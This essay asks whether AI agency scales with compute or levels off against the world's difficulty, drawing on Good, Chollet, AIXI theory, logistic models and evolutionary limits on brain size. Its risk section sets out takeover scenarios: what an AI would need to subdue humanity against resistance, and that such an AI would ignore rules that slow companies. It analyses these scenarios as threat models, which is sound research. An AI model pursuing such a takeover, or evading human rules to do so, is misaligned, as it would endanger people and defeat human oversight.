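# Does agency keep growing with computing power, or does the difficulty of the real world level it off?

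## What does it mean to say that agency levels off as computing power grows?

AI systems have grown more capable largely because developers train and run them with more computing power. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect this growth to continue much further. They argue that a machine with enough computing power would out-think all of humanity and then achieve its goals whatever people did to stop it. Sceptics reply that thinking is less effective than this because the world is uncertain and responds slowly, and many problems have far more possible answers than any machine could search. A machine with a thousand times the computing power might be only somewhat better at getting things done, and past some point extra computing power might add almost nothing.

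People on both sides use "levelling off" loosely, which causes much of the disagreement. Some mean that progress slows and others that it stops. They also differ in whether they are talking about minds or economies.

### The terms

Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run an AI system, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Effective compute also accounts for better algorithms, which do the same work with fewer operations. If a new method halves the operations a job takes, the same machines have twice the effective compute.

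Computing power is different from intelligence. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Stephen Wolfram argues that almost any computing system above a low threshold, natural or man-made, already behaves in as sophisticated a way as anything can. He thinks brains are distinctive because they reduce a great deal of sensory data to a decision about what to do next. A turbulent river does a vast amount of computation in this sense, but it doesn't solve problems. Intelligence, then, means skill at learning, predicting and solving problems across many kinds of task. It has no natural unit. IQ scores only rank people against other people, so it is unclear what a machine "with an IQ of 10,000" would be.

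Agency is the ability to bring about chosen outcomes in the world. In a 2023 interview with Michaël Trazzi, The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach defined it as "the ability to change the future", and said that the argument about AI is ultimately about agency and not about intelligence. The two come apart easily. Agency depends on intelligence but also on information, resources and time, which is why a brilliant prisoner in solitary confinement has very little of it and a dull king may have a lot. (Writers on AI risk also use the word for something else, namely having goals and pursuing them. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk*, for example, treats it as an open question whether advanced AI will be an agent at all or something more like a tool. The question here is how far such a system would get if it did pursue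 a goal.)

Difficulty is how much ability a task demands for a given chance of success. In chess, the opponent's rating measures it. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 200 points above the opponent should take about 76 per cent of the points in their games, a player 400 above about 91 per cent, and a player 800 above about 99 per cent. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 200 rating points every year. Its rating climbs in a straight line, but its results against that opponent barely improve after the fourth year, because it already takes nearly all the points. So anyone who claims that agency levels off has to specify what they are measuring, and against what.

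### From Good to the puzzle of 2026

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic version of the optimistic case in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than humans could. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument assumes that each machine can improve on itself by enough to keep the process going.

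*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a recent paper from the research group Forethought, argues that once AI can replace human researchers, it would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, goes further in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He expects much of the acceleration to come before AI matches people in every area, so that an intelligence explosion would already be well under way when human-level AI arrives.

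The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in a long series of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single project might improve its own AI so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected progress to come from many small contributions by many firms, so the whole economy would speed up without any one machine pulling far ahead. In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued more directly against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, along with a body, an environment and a culture. He also argued that science, which already uses its own results to improve itself, advances at a roughly steady pace even though the resources going into it grow exponentially.

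Bach discussed the subject in a debate with Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. The notes to MLST's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk* (2023) list a chapter on "the scalability of intelligence" and summarise Bach as arguing that general intelligence comes from civilisations rather than individuals. If that is right, we should compare a powerful AI with a whole civilisation, including its libraries and laboratories, rather than with one clever person.

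In The Inside View interview, Bach does not go on to say that agency, relative to the difficulty of reality, is not linear in computation, though that would be a short step. His nearest remark is that fifty-year predictions are usually terrible because too many factors interact. But he also expects AI to help people foresee the consequences of their decisions, which suggests the opposite. Nor does he seem to expect the real world to keep clever machines weak. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, he calls a single dominant AI the natural outcome, since AIs that can move between machines could merge, and he grants that machines in control of processes vital to life on Earth might cause large-scale disasters.

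The dispute came back in 2026 because AI had become very good at some things without much else changing. The economist Noah Smith described this in July on his blog, Noahpinion. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, and Terence Tao, whom Smith calls the greatest living mathematician, had used AI to help him understand the solution. Around the same time, AI settled an important open question in quantum cryptography. Yet people still drove to work and sat in front of a computer, employment had held up, and productivity growth was decent but not amazing. Long-distance trucking, which many had expected to be automated well before mathematics, employed slightly more people than a decade earlier.

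Smith himself thinks individual human minds may already be near the point of diminishing returns, so machines might never be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. Even so, Smith thinks machine intelligence could deliver huge gains in productivity. A month later, the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) went further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that real decisions involve so many interacting variables that no physical computer could work out the best way to pursue a goal, and that language models in any case have no drive of their own to dominate anyone.

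The fact that daily life has not changed is weak evidence for any kind of ceiling. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, and the models that impressed mathematicians in the summer of 2026 were new. Even if daily life never changed, that alone would not show where the process had stalled.

### Where the returns might diminish

Turning computing power into power over the world takes three steps. Compute has to produce intelligence, intelligence has to produce success at particular tasks, and those successes have to add up to power over how things turn out. Each step has its own returns, which could diminish, and the critics Smith quotes are mostly talking about different steps.

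In a series of posts in March 2026, Chollet conjectured that intelligence itself has an optimal form, which able humans already approach, so further improvement would soon become marginal. If so, the first step, from computing power to intelligence, levels off. Developers could add more compute and get minds that are faster and have better memories, but are not dramatically smarter.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place the difficulty a step later, in what extra intelligence can achieve. Even if machines became far more intelligent than people, they argue, most real-world tasks would leave them little room to do better, because chance limits how well anybody can do and trained humans are already close to that limit. Clifford Sosin, another writer whom Smith quotes, has a related worry about reasoning, which fills the gaps between known facts. He thinks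 it does this very well in mathematics and programming, where the gaps are smooth and a solver can check the answer, but much less well in the complex systems that make up most of the world, where only contact with reality produces new facts.

Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about science and biotechnology, places the limit at the last step, where success at tasks turns into economic growth. She argues that governance and other "frictions" will hold back the economic effect of machines, however intelligent they are and however well they do what people ask. If she is right, a country could get the growth by removing those frictions, whereas no reform would help if intelligence itself had reached a limit, as Chollet argues.

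Some arguments could describe either a limit on minds or a limit on the task. Smith remarks that Tao seems superhuman at mathematics but like a fairly smart, normal person when choosing where to have lunch, and suspects that it may not be mathematically possible to be much better at choosing lunch. Smith takes this as a sign that humans are near the maximum in judgement and intuition. It is at least as plausible that the limit lies in the task, because the choice matters little and there is too little information for a far greater mind to use. The two readings give different predictions about a task with more room for improvement, such as designing a drug. On Smith's reading, no mind could have much better judgement than a human's to apply to it, while the other reading leaves open that a mind with better judgement could do much better.

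Leahy states the view that none of these limits binds about as plainly as anyone. In the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets*, he imagines an alien with an IQ of 3,000 million and expects that it could take arbitrary amounts of money out of the financial markets, forever. It is plausible that such an alien would beat human traders, but the literal claim is too strong, because markets hold a finite amount of money and traders stop dealing with someone who always wins. The alien would have to keep finding people willing to take the other side of its trades, and that limit comes from the world rather than from the alien's intelligence.

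Diminishing returns at one step don't imply diminishing returns across the whole chain, because a later step can offset them. Suppose a lot of extra compute makes a trading program only slightly faster. If the faster of two programs wins every trade, that slight improvement can take a program from no trades to all of them. Elections, patents and wars are somewhat similar, in that a small difference in ability can make a large difference in outcome when the winner takes most of the prize.

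A hard ceiling on how smart minds can get would also put a ceiling on everything later, if everything later depended only on how smart they were. But compute can also run the same mind faster, or run a million of them. Smith relies on this to predict large economic gains. Birth rates limit the number of human minds, whereas anyone with the money can build another data centre and run more AI agents side by side. A limit on the intelligence of a single mind therefore doesn't equally limit what many such minds could do together, although they would still be limited by the need to coordinate and to wait for the physical world.

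### Slowing down, stopping, and stopping near us

Saying that agency levels off as computing power grows can mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that agency grows less than proportionally with compute. A stronger claim is that agency has a ceiling that no amount of compute can pass. The strongest adds that this ceiling is not far above what humans can already do. The strongest claim implies the other two, but people arguing informally often make the mistake of inferring a stronger claim from a weaker one.

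Gains from extra compute can keep shrinking without the total ever levelling off. Suppose an AI improves in rounds that each take the same amount of extra compute. In one case, the gain in round *n* is 10/*n* points, so the AI gains ten points, then five, then about 3.3, then 2.5. In a second case, each gain is half the one before, so it gains ten points, then five, then 2.5, then 1.25. Economists would say that both cases show diminishing returns. In the first, the total is about 29 after ten rounds and about 75 after a thousand, and with enough rounds it passes any number. Only the second shows saturation, which means that output approaches a ceiling, because its total gets closer to 20 but never reaches it. The first two rounds are identical, so an observer who had seen only those couldn't tell which case it was, and with noisy measurements it would take many more rounds to tell.

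Ability that grows slowly with compute can still seem to rise quickly if compute itself grows fast enough. Suppose ability rises only one step each time compute increases tenfold. Developers who multiplied their compute by ten every three years would see ability rise one step every three years, until they ran out of money, chips or electricity. Growth would then stop because of those shortages, not because of anything about intelligence or the world.

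A ceiling also doesn't have to be near human level, so knowing that a task has one is of very little use until we know how human performance compares with it. In noughts and crosses, a child can reach the ceiling by learning never to lose, and a superintelligence could do no better against a careful player. Chess has a ceiling too, since it is a finite game and perfect play exists, but that ceiling is above the best human play, because chess programs have been able to beat every living person for many years.

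Narayanan and Kapoor's position is more informative than a general remark about limits because it includes a prediction that events could prove wrong. As Smith quotes them, they accept that AI far surpasses humans at chess, but think that relatively few real-world tasks are like chess. They think forecasting geopolitical events such as elections is not, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at it. They are most confident that AI won't outperform teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools, but the prediction covers trained humans in general, so a machine that clearly beat trained forecasters working alone would already count against it.

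Heylighen's argument is harder to pin to any of the three claims. He reasons that when many variables interact, the number of possible outcomes grows so quickly that no physical computer can evaluate them all. This rules out perfect planning for people as well as AIs, yet people run companies and win wars with imperfect plans. To establish a limit on an AI's agency, he would need to show how good an approximate plan can be and how much it improves with more compute, and neither follows from the impossibility of perfect planning.

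### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

In a typical takeover scenario, developers build AIs that become smarter and smarter and have aims that nobody intended. Nate Soares, who wrote a book on the danger with Yudkowsky, described the end of the story on the podcast Clearer Thinking: very smart things rearrange the world for their own strange purposes, and people die as a side effect. For this to happen the AI must want something that conflicts with human survival, and it must also be able to get it against resistance. The debate about levelling off concerns only the second condition. (Much of Heylighen's paper is about the first, which is one reason why it doesn't settle the question of limits even for a reader whom it persuades.)

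The resistance would come from governments, armies and companies with their own computers, and quite possibly from other AIs. No human has ever had a large enough advantage over the rest of humanity to subdue it alone. The scenario therefore needs an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, with a kind of advantage no individual has ever had. Whether extra compute could provide it depends heavily on which of the claims about growth is true.

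If agency keeps growing, but more slowly than compute, AI may still gain the advantage, only later and at greater expense. A ceiling far above human level would offer little reassurance. A ceiling close to human level would offer much more, because it would rule out a single mind that outwits everyone, though not a very large number of able minds working at high speed. In the MLST debate, Leahy replied to this whole line of argument that limits exist, but that humanity would probably be in danger before AI reached them.

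It also matters at which step the returns diminish. The frictions Teslo describes slow down a company that applies for permits and waits for approval. An AI trying to seize control would still have to wait for factories to build things and for experiments to finish, but it would not apply for permits. Rules are part of what kept daily life unchanged in 2026, and they would not slow down an AI that ignored them.

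## Is there an upper limit to intelligence, and what shape is the curve below it?

Psychologists who design exams have a simple formula, the logistic model, for how success depends on ability. A person of a given ability gets a question of a given difficulty right with probability

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Ability and difficulty share one scale, and the chance of success depends only on the gap between them. When the two are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e (about 2.7). Chess ratings use the same formula in smaller units, so one unit of ability equals about 174 rating points.

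To relate success to compute, we also need to know how much ability increases with compute. For illustration, we assume that each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to ability.

| Compute | Ability | Success on a task of difficulty 0 | Success on a task of difficulty 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 73% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 2 | 88% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 95% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 98% | 27% |

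On the easy task, the tenfold increases bring 23 percentage points, then 15, then 7, then 3. On the hard task they bring about 1, 3, 7 and 15. It is the same mind in both columns. Someone who tested it only on the easy task would think it had nearly stopped improving, and someone who tested it only on the hard task would think it was taking off. (The hard task flattens too in the end, once ability is well past 5.)

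Success on the hard task "takes off" only when gains are measured per tenfold increase in compute. The first tenfold increase takes nine more units of compute and adds about one point, while the last takes 9,000 more and adds 15 points. Per unit of compute, returns diminish on both tasks from the start. Success on hard tasks would at first grow faster than compute only if each tenfold increase added more than about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten) to ability.

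Whether such a mind levels off in the world as a whole depends on how many tasks there are at each difficulty. If there are 100 tasks at every whole-number level, and the levels go on forever, then each tenfold increase in compute always adds about 100 successes. If the number of tasks instead halves from each level to the next (100, 50, 25 and so on), there are only 200 tasks in all, and before long each tenfold increase adds about half as many successes as the one before. If there are more hard tasks than easy ones, successes come faster with every step until the tasks run out. Nobody has counted the real world's tasks by difficulty, and a count wouldn't be enough anyway, since one vaccine may be worth more than a million easy jobs.

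The formula also assumes that enough ability makes success nearly certain, which is false wherever luck plays a part. *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), describes a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins only half the time however intelligent the player is.

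Repeated attempts have the opposite effect. At ability 3, the mind in the table has a 12 per cent chance of succeeding at the hard task in one attempt, but about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. This greatly helps a mathematician, who can discard failed proofs, but is much less useful to someone planning a coup, because the first failure reveals the plan.

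### A score that cannot exceed 1

Legg and Hutter used the coin game to introduce a definition of intelligence that would apply to any possible machine. In their setup, an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions, exchanges signals with an environment. In each round the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward represents whatever the agent might have to achieve, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

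They admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, however long the interaction lasts. This spares them from having to decide how much a reward now is worth compared with a reward later. The agent's result in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect there. Its overall score is a weighted sum of its results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

score = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

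Here K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reproduces the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for most. The weights add up to no more than 1, and no V is above 1, so no score can be above 1. This maximum follows from how Legg and Hutter defined the scale, so it isn't evidence that intelligence itself has a limit.

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler ones more credence. It updates these credences by Bayes' rule as it makes observations, and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It therefore explores only when it expects the information to increase its total reward. AIXI doesn't get the best result in every environment, but no other agent has a higher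 weighted average across them.

No computer can carry out AIXI's full calculation. To weigh its hypotheses exactly, AIXI would have to run every possible program, including programs that compute forever without producing the next signal, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never finish.

A computer could approximate AIXI by considering only programs up to a certain length and cutting each one off after a certain time. But the number of candidate programs doubles with each extra bit of length, so allowing twenty more bits means about a million times as much work. Planning grows in a similar way, since four possible actions at each step give about a million sequences over ten steps and four million over eleven. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, concludes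 that brute-force versions of AIXI would need very rapidly growing compute for linear gains in intelligence.

This is the closest the theory comes to a law of diminishing returns, and it applies to brute-force search. Genewein and colleagues point out that giving brute-force search more compute fails in nearly every serious domain, including chess, and that the gains have come from making the search more efficient. A good chess program, for example, ignores most possible moves. How fast intelligence grows with compute therefore depends on how quickly people, or AIs, find better methods, and the AIXI results don't settle that.

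The maximum score also doesn't tell us how far below it humans are. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks whether humans are so far below the maximum that the rise of AI would look like an explosion to us, or so close to it that even machines with enormous compute would be "more intelligent but not incomprehensibly so". He doubts that people are near-optimal but says he can't rule it out. He also notes that in a society of agents all very close to the maximum, a minute advantage in score might still decide who survives.

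Nobody can calculate the human score exactly, either. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the exact value in the limit, so any practical test has to approximate it.

Even an exact human score would be hard to interpret. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight below 10⁻³⁰, and our world almost certainly takes far more than 100 bits. A machine that was unbeatable in our world and hopeless in all others would therefore score close to zero. Genewein and colleagues mention a milder form of this criticism, that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to work in ours. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal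 to Occam's razor (the rule of preferring the simplest explanation) that leads to these weights. Different weights could reverse the ranking of two agents.

### Limits on any mind

The DeepMind report also lists six kinds of limit that would hold for any superintelligence, whatever its score. Some come from fundamental physics. No signal travels faster than light, a finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. These limits are real but far off. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so the 20 watts that run a human brain could in principle erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Common estimates of the number of signals passing between a brain's neurons are roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ a second. The comparison is rough, because a signal is not the same thing as an erased bit, but it would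 have to be off by a factor of millions for the human brain to be near the physical limit.

Two other limits, real time and the manipulation of matter, look much more likely to be important in practice. An experiment that nobody can simulate accurately has to be run in real time, and this includes most experiments on living bodies and whole economies. Some arrangements of matter are impossible to build with finite space and energy, and the rest still take time and materials to build.

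Another limit is what Genewein and colleagues call observability. Any mind has incomplete knowledge and instruments of finite precision, which restricts what it can predict and control, severely so in chaotic systems such as the weather. Results in complexity theory also suggest that some problems need more computation than any machine could supply. Genewein and colleagues note, though, that these results often concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do well with far less computation.

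The last limit on the list is logic. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. These theorems apply to human mathematicians too, so they are no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level.

The authors concede that it is hard to tell from this list whether a superintelligence could do some particular thing, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. That is a large concession, because people disagree about particular things like these. We would need to know a lot more about ageing to find out whether a much better mind could cure it.

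They do think it unlikely that AI will plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AIs working together. They argue that digital minds can run faster on better hardware, hold far more in working memory, copy themselves complete with everything they have learned, and share experience at high bandwidth. A thousand copies of an able AI could all have what any one of them has learned, which no team of humans can manage. This is a good argument against a plateau exactly at our level, but it doesn't show how far above our level the plateau would be.

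A plateau might also come well before any of these fundamental limits. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, lists several lower points where a self-improving AI could stop. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network far worse than the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack information that nobody ever put into words. A first AI might also have flaws that stop it from improving itself very far. Ord complains that people tend to assume a self-improving AI would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then imagine it as perfectly rational or all-knowing.

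A limit on what silicon chips or neural networks can do would apply only to that technology, and a new technology could exceed it. So if AI progress stopped at some point, that alone wouldn't show that intelligence had reached its upper limit.

### Chollet's ball

In March 2026, François Chollet conjectured that able humans are already close to the best form intelligence can take. This depends on his definition of intelligence as a conversion ratio, which Ord explains as capability per unit of input, where the input can include training data, built-in knowledge and computation. In posts quoted in Noah Smith's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, Chollet says that increasing intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, and a ball that is already almost spherical can't get much rounder.

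We know he is right about some problems. If you toss a roughly fair coin 100 times, the share of heads will typically miss the coin's true bias by about five percentage points. Without other information about the coin, even a far more intelligent person can't do appreciably better than someone who just counts the heads. The general reason, according to Smith, is that data contain limited information, so even a model with infinite compute could get only so much out of them.

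Hector Zenil of King's College London builds a similar limit into his definition of superintelligence. He told Nautilus, in *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), that a superintelligent system would be flawless at picking out the key features of data and at making predictions "where predictions are possible", so it could not improve at either. Zenil adds that it would by definition be superhuman, which places the limit above human ability.

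Chollet accepts that smart individuals aren't quite at the optimum, and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall. He thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

Even if Chollet is right about the ratio, a limit on the ratio doesn't limit the total. A large ship's engine turns fuel into work perhaps one and a half times as efficiently as a car's, but it is hundreds of times more powerful because it burns so much more fuel. Similarly, a machine that learned no more from each page than a good student does, but read a million times as many pages, would know far more than the student. Chollet could answer that this is knowledge rather than intelligence. By his definition it is, but then his limit on intelligence doesn't limit agency.

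The most detailed reply is Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Towell accepts that people learn very efficiently from few examples, but argues that they do so only on the kinds of problem their ancestors faced. He bases this on the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no method beats all others across every possible problem. I think the theorem supports him less than he supposes. It gives equal weight to all possible problems, most of which have no pattern, while the real world is full of patterns. One method could therefore be better than another on every problem anyone will ever meet. But Towell doesn't really need the theorem, because evolution shaped human brains on a narrow range of problems, and that alone makes it unlikely that they are near the optimum on all the others.

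Towell's example is working memory. People can keep about seven things in mind at once. Someone can write down 500 variables in a notebook, but they still have to think about them a few at a time and may never notice a pattern that involves dozens of them together. Among 500 variables there are about 125,000 pairs and more than 20 million triples. He thinks this limit is why biologists struggled for decades to predict how proteins fold, even with supercomputers. The shape of a protein depends on all its parts acting on one another at once. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding program, handles these interactions together and predicts the shapes correctly.

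Chollet could say that AlphaFold is an external tool, since people built it and use it. But if a tool can do thinking that people can't, a superintelligence would also count as a tool. The claim that humans with tools are close to the optimum would then be true no matter what machines could do, and we couldn't use it to judge how people compare with a machine that doesn't take their orders.

Towell also worries that people can't follow the reasoning behind such predictions. But people may be able to follow what a mind is doing and still have no chance against it, as in chess. Davidmanheim (2025) observes in *Davidmanheim's Shortform* that a person can watch the games of AlphaZero, DeepMind's superhuman chess program, and understand what it is doing. If superintelligence turned out like this, Chollet's ball would fairly describe how it looked to us, but we would still lose to it.

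Some of the evidence for Chollet's view, the gap between human and AI scores on ARC, is out of date. ARC is a set of abstract puzzles that Chollet designed to test learning from few examples. Towell cites human scores of about 85 per cent and much lower scores for AI, but OpenAI's o3 model had already closed that gap on the first version of the test in December 2024, scoring 87.5 per cent using a very large amount of computing power. This doesn't refute Chollet, because models are trained on far more text than any person could read, and a score alone doesn't show how efficiently they used it.

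Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a simpler reply in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on their book's website. They agree that intelligence isn't a single number and that extra intelligence may run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but they see no reason why a plateau should be close to the human range. Humans have plenty of limitations too, yet there is a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* adds that chimps may well be better than people at a few specific things, but that this stops mattering once people can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases.

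The comparison shows that a large gap between two kinds of mind is possible. It doesn't show that there is room for another gap of the same size above us, and Chollet doubts that there is. On the evidence so far, I think he is probably right that learning has an optimum. But I also think nobody has shown that people are near it, except in simple cases like the coin.

### Does the shape depend on the scale?

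Everything so far has assumed that the curve has a meaningful shape. Mike Brock, who writes the newsletter Notes from the Circus, disputes this in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. He criticizes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for writing that the intelligence of an AI model is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the economic value of "linearly increasing" intelligence is super-exponential. Brock argues that we can only say something increases linearly if we have a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts, and that nobody has shown that intelligence has one.

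The shape of the curve can depend on the scale used to measure ability, even where everyone agrees who is better than whom. Ord gives the example of chess. Chess programs' ratings have risen in a roughly straight line, so researchers sometimes say the programs have improved only linearly. But a rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength, which gives the odds of beating an opponent. The same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Neither description is wrong, and Ord says that AI progress more generally could show increasing returns on one reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another.

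Reliability has the same problem. A program that gets 90 per cent of its tasks right fails about once in ten tasks. At 99 per cent it fails once in a hundred, and at 99.9 per cent once in a thousand. The improvements shrink from 9 percentage points to 0.9, but each one multiplies the number of tasks per failure by ten. Ord points out that a measure like tasks per failure can go to infinity just because the program has reached 100 per cent. Hutter similarly replaces the intelligence score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*), which grows without limit as *I* approaches 1. He doesn't think this turns a bounded improvement into a real explosion, and finds the original scale more plausible.

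I don't think either scale is the true one, because the right scale depends on what the program is for. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and fails if any one of them fails. A program that is 90 per cent reliable at each step completes the plan about 0.003 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent it completes the plan 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. The last improvement takes the plan from a probable failure to a probable success, even though it adds less than one point per step and would look like levelling off to someone who measured only single steps.

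Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, can lead to the same mistake. A new benchmark is useful only if current models fail most of it, and no model can score above 100 per cent. Scores therefore start low and, if models keep improving, flatten near the top, whether ability is growing quickly or slowly. They flatten because the models can already answer almost all the questions.

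Brock's objection also applies to the logistic model, since its unit of ability comes from the formula. But we can restate the assumption behind the table without mentioning ability, by saying that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success on a given task by 2.7. Anyone can test that by counting successes. We can also remove intelligence from Altman's two claims by combining them. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, and value grows faster than exponentially with intelligence, then value eventually grows more than in proportion to resources. The combined claim relates compute to money, which both have units, so it doesn't need a scale of intelligence.

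## Why has evolution not produced minds much smarter than ours?

Some people cite evolution as evidence that humans are near a limit of intelligence. The essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who asks what evidence we have that the limit "is not us". Natural selection has acted on nervous systems for more than 500 million years and has produced one species that builds telescopes. Humans don't seem to have become much cleverer in the last few tens of thousands of years.

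The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence helped our ancestors to survive and have children.
2. It was partly heritable, and selection had enough time to raise it further.
3. It didn't rise much further.
4. Beyond roughly our level, then, extra intelligence wasn't worth its price.

The second premise is stronger than it looks. Animal breeders predict how far a trait will shift in one generation by multiplying its heritability (the share of the variation that comes from genes) by how far the parents exceed the average. Suppose half the variation in intelligence was genetic, and parents were on average only 0.3 IQ points above their generation's average. The next generation would gain 0.15 points, too little to notice. After 1,000 generations, or somewhat under 30,000 years, the gain would be 150 points. Genetic variation might run out before then, but if intelligence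 really stood still, the net advantage of being smart must have been very small.

Greater intelligence may bring little net advantage either because its benefits are small or because its drawbacks are large. In one hypothetical species, each step up in intelligence adds 10 units of reproductive success, while the drawbacks of successive steps subtract 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 units. Selection favors the first five steps but not the sixth, which subtracts more than it adds. In a second species, the benefit halves with each step (32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1) and the drawbacks always subtract 1.5. Selection stops after five steps here too. A biologist who knew only where the two species had stopped couldn't tell in which one the benefits had shrunk and in which the drawbacks had grown.

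If all the drawbacks shrank to a tenth of their size, the species with the constant benefit would climb to step 50 and get ten times its previous benefit. The species with the shrinking benefit would climb three more steps and gain less than 3 per cent. The drawbacks are different for a machine than for an animal, so the outlook for AI depends on which of these two species humans resemble, and we can't tell which from the fact that evolution stopped.

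### What a bigger brain costs

According to *The Wisdom of Nature*, a paper on human enhancement by Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), the human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. In newborns the share is about 60 per cent. An adult's brain uses 20 watts, so one that was 10 per cent larger would need about 2 watts more, or 40 kilocalories a day. Over a year that adds up to about a week's food, and in a bad year the extra need could be fatal.

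In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis: a richer diet allowed our ancestors to have smaller guts, which freed energy for larger brains. But when Ana Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 species of mammal in 2011, they found no tendency for those with larger brains to have smaller guts, after adjusting for body fat. In 2016 Herman Pontzer and colleagues reported that humans burn more energy than other apes. The difference from chimpanzees, adjusted for body size, is about 400 kilocalories a day, which is about what a human brain uses. Our ancestors may therefore have fuelled their larger brains mostly by finding more food.

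The birth canal is the most famous constraint on brain size and also the most disputed. Traditionally, the argument is that babies with larger heads would need mothers with wider pelvises, which would make walking inefficient. But in 2015 Anna Warrener and colleagues found that people with wider hips used no more energy when walking or running. If pregnancy ends when it does because the mother can't supply the growing baby with energy any faster, as Holly Dunsworth and colleagues suggested in 2012, then energy is the limit here too.

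A baby's brain can also do most of its growing after birth, as in humans, but the child then depends on adults for years. Bostrom and Sandberg note that late maturity was much riskier for our ancestors than it is today. If 2 per cent of children die each year and a mutation delays adulthood by five years, about a tenth of the carriers who would otherwise have reached adulthood die during the delay, and the survivors need about 11 per cent more children to make up for it.

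Larger brains are also harder to wire. If every neuron connected to a fixed share of all the others, doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the number of connections. Large brains avoid this by connecting each neuron to a smaller share of the rest, which leaves distant regions less able to work together. Signals also have farther to travel. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 100 metres a second, but fast fibres are thick, so adding more of them pushes the regions farther apart. Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but *There are no free lunches* points out that cortical neurons are already close to the size at which they start to misfire at random.

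Several of these costs rise faster than brain size, as in the species whose benefit stayed constant. So costs plausibly stopped brain growth, though the benefit could also have been shrinking.

### Breeding smarter fish and flies

Breeding experiments are a more direct way to find out what disadvantages intelligence brings. In the best known, biologists at Uppsala University in Sweden bred guppies, small tropical fish, for brain size. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the design. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so the team let each pair produce at least two broods first, then weighed the parents' brains and chose which broods to keep. They started with three groups of 75 pairs. From each group they founded a large-brained line, using offspring of the top quarter of pairs for brain size relative to body length,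 and a small-brained line, using offspring of the bottom quarter. They repeated the selection in later generations.

After two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were about 9 per cent larger relative to body size than those in the small-brained lines. Large-brained females were better at learning which number of symbols on a card led to food. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts (by about 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females) and about 19 per cent fewer offspring.

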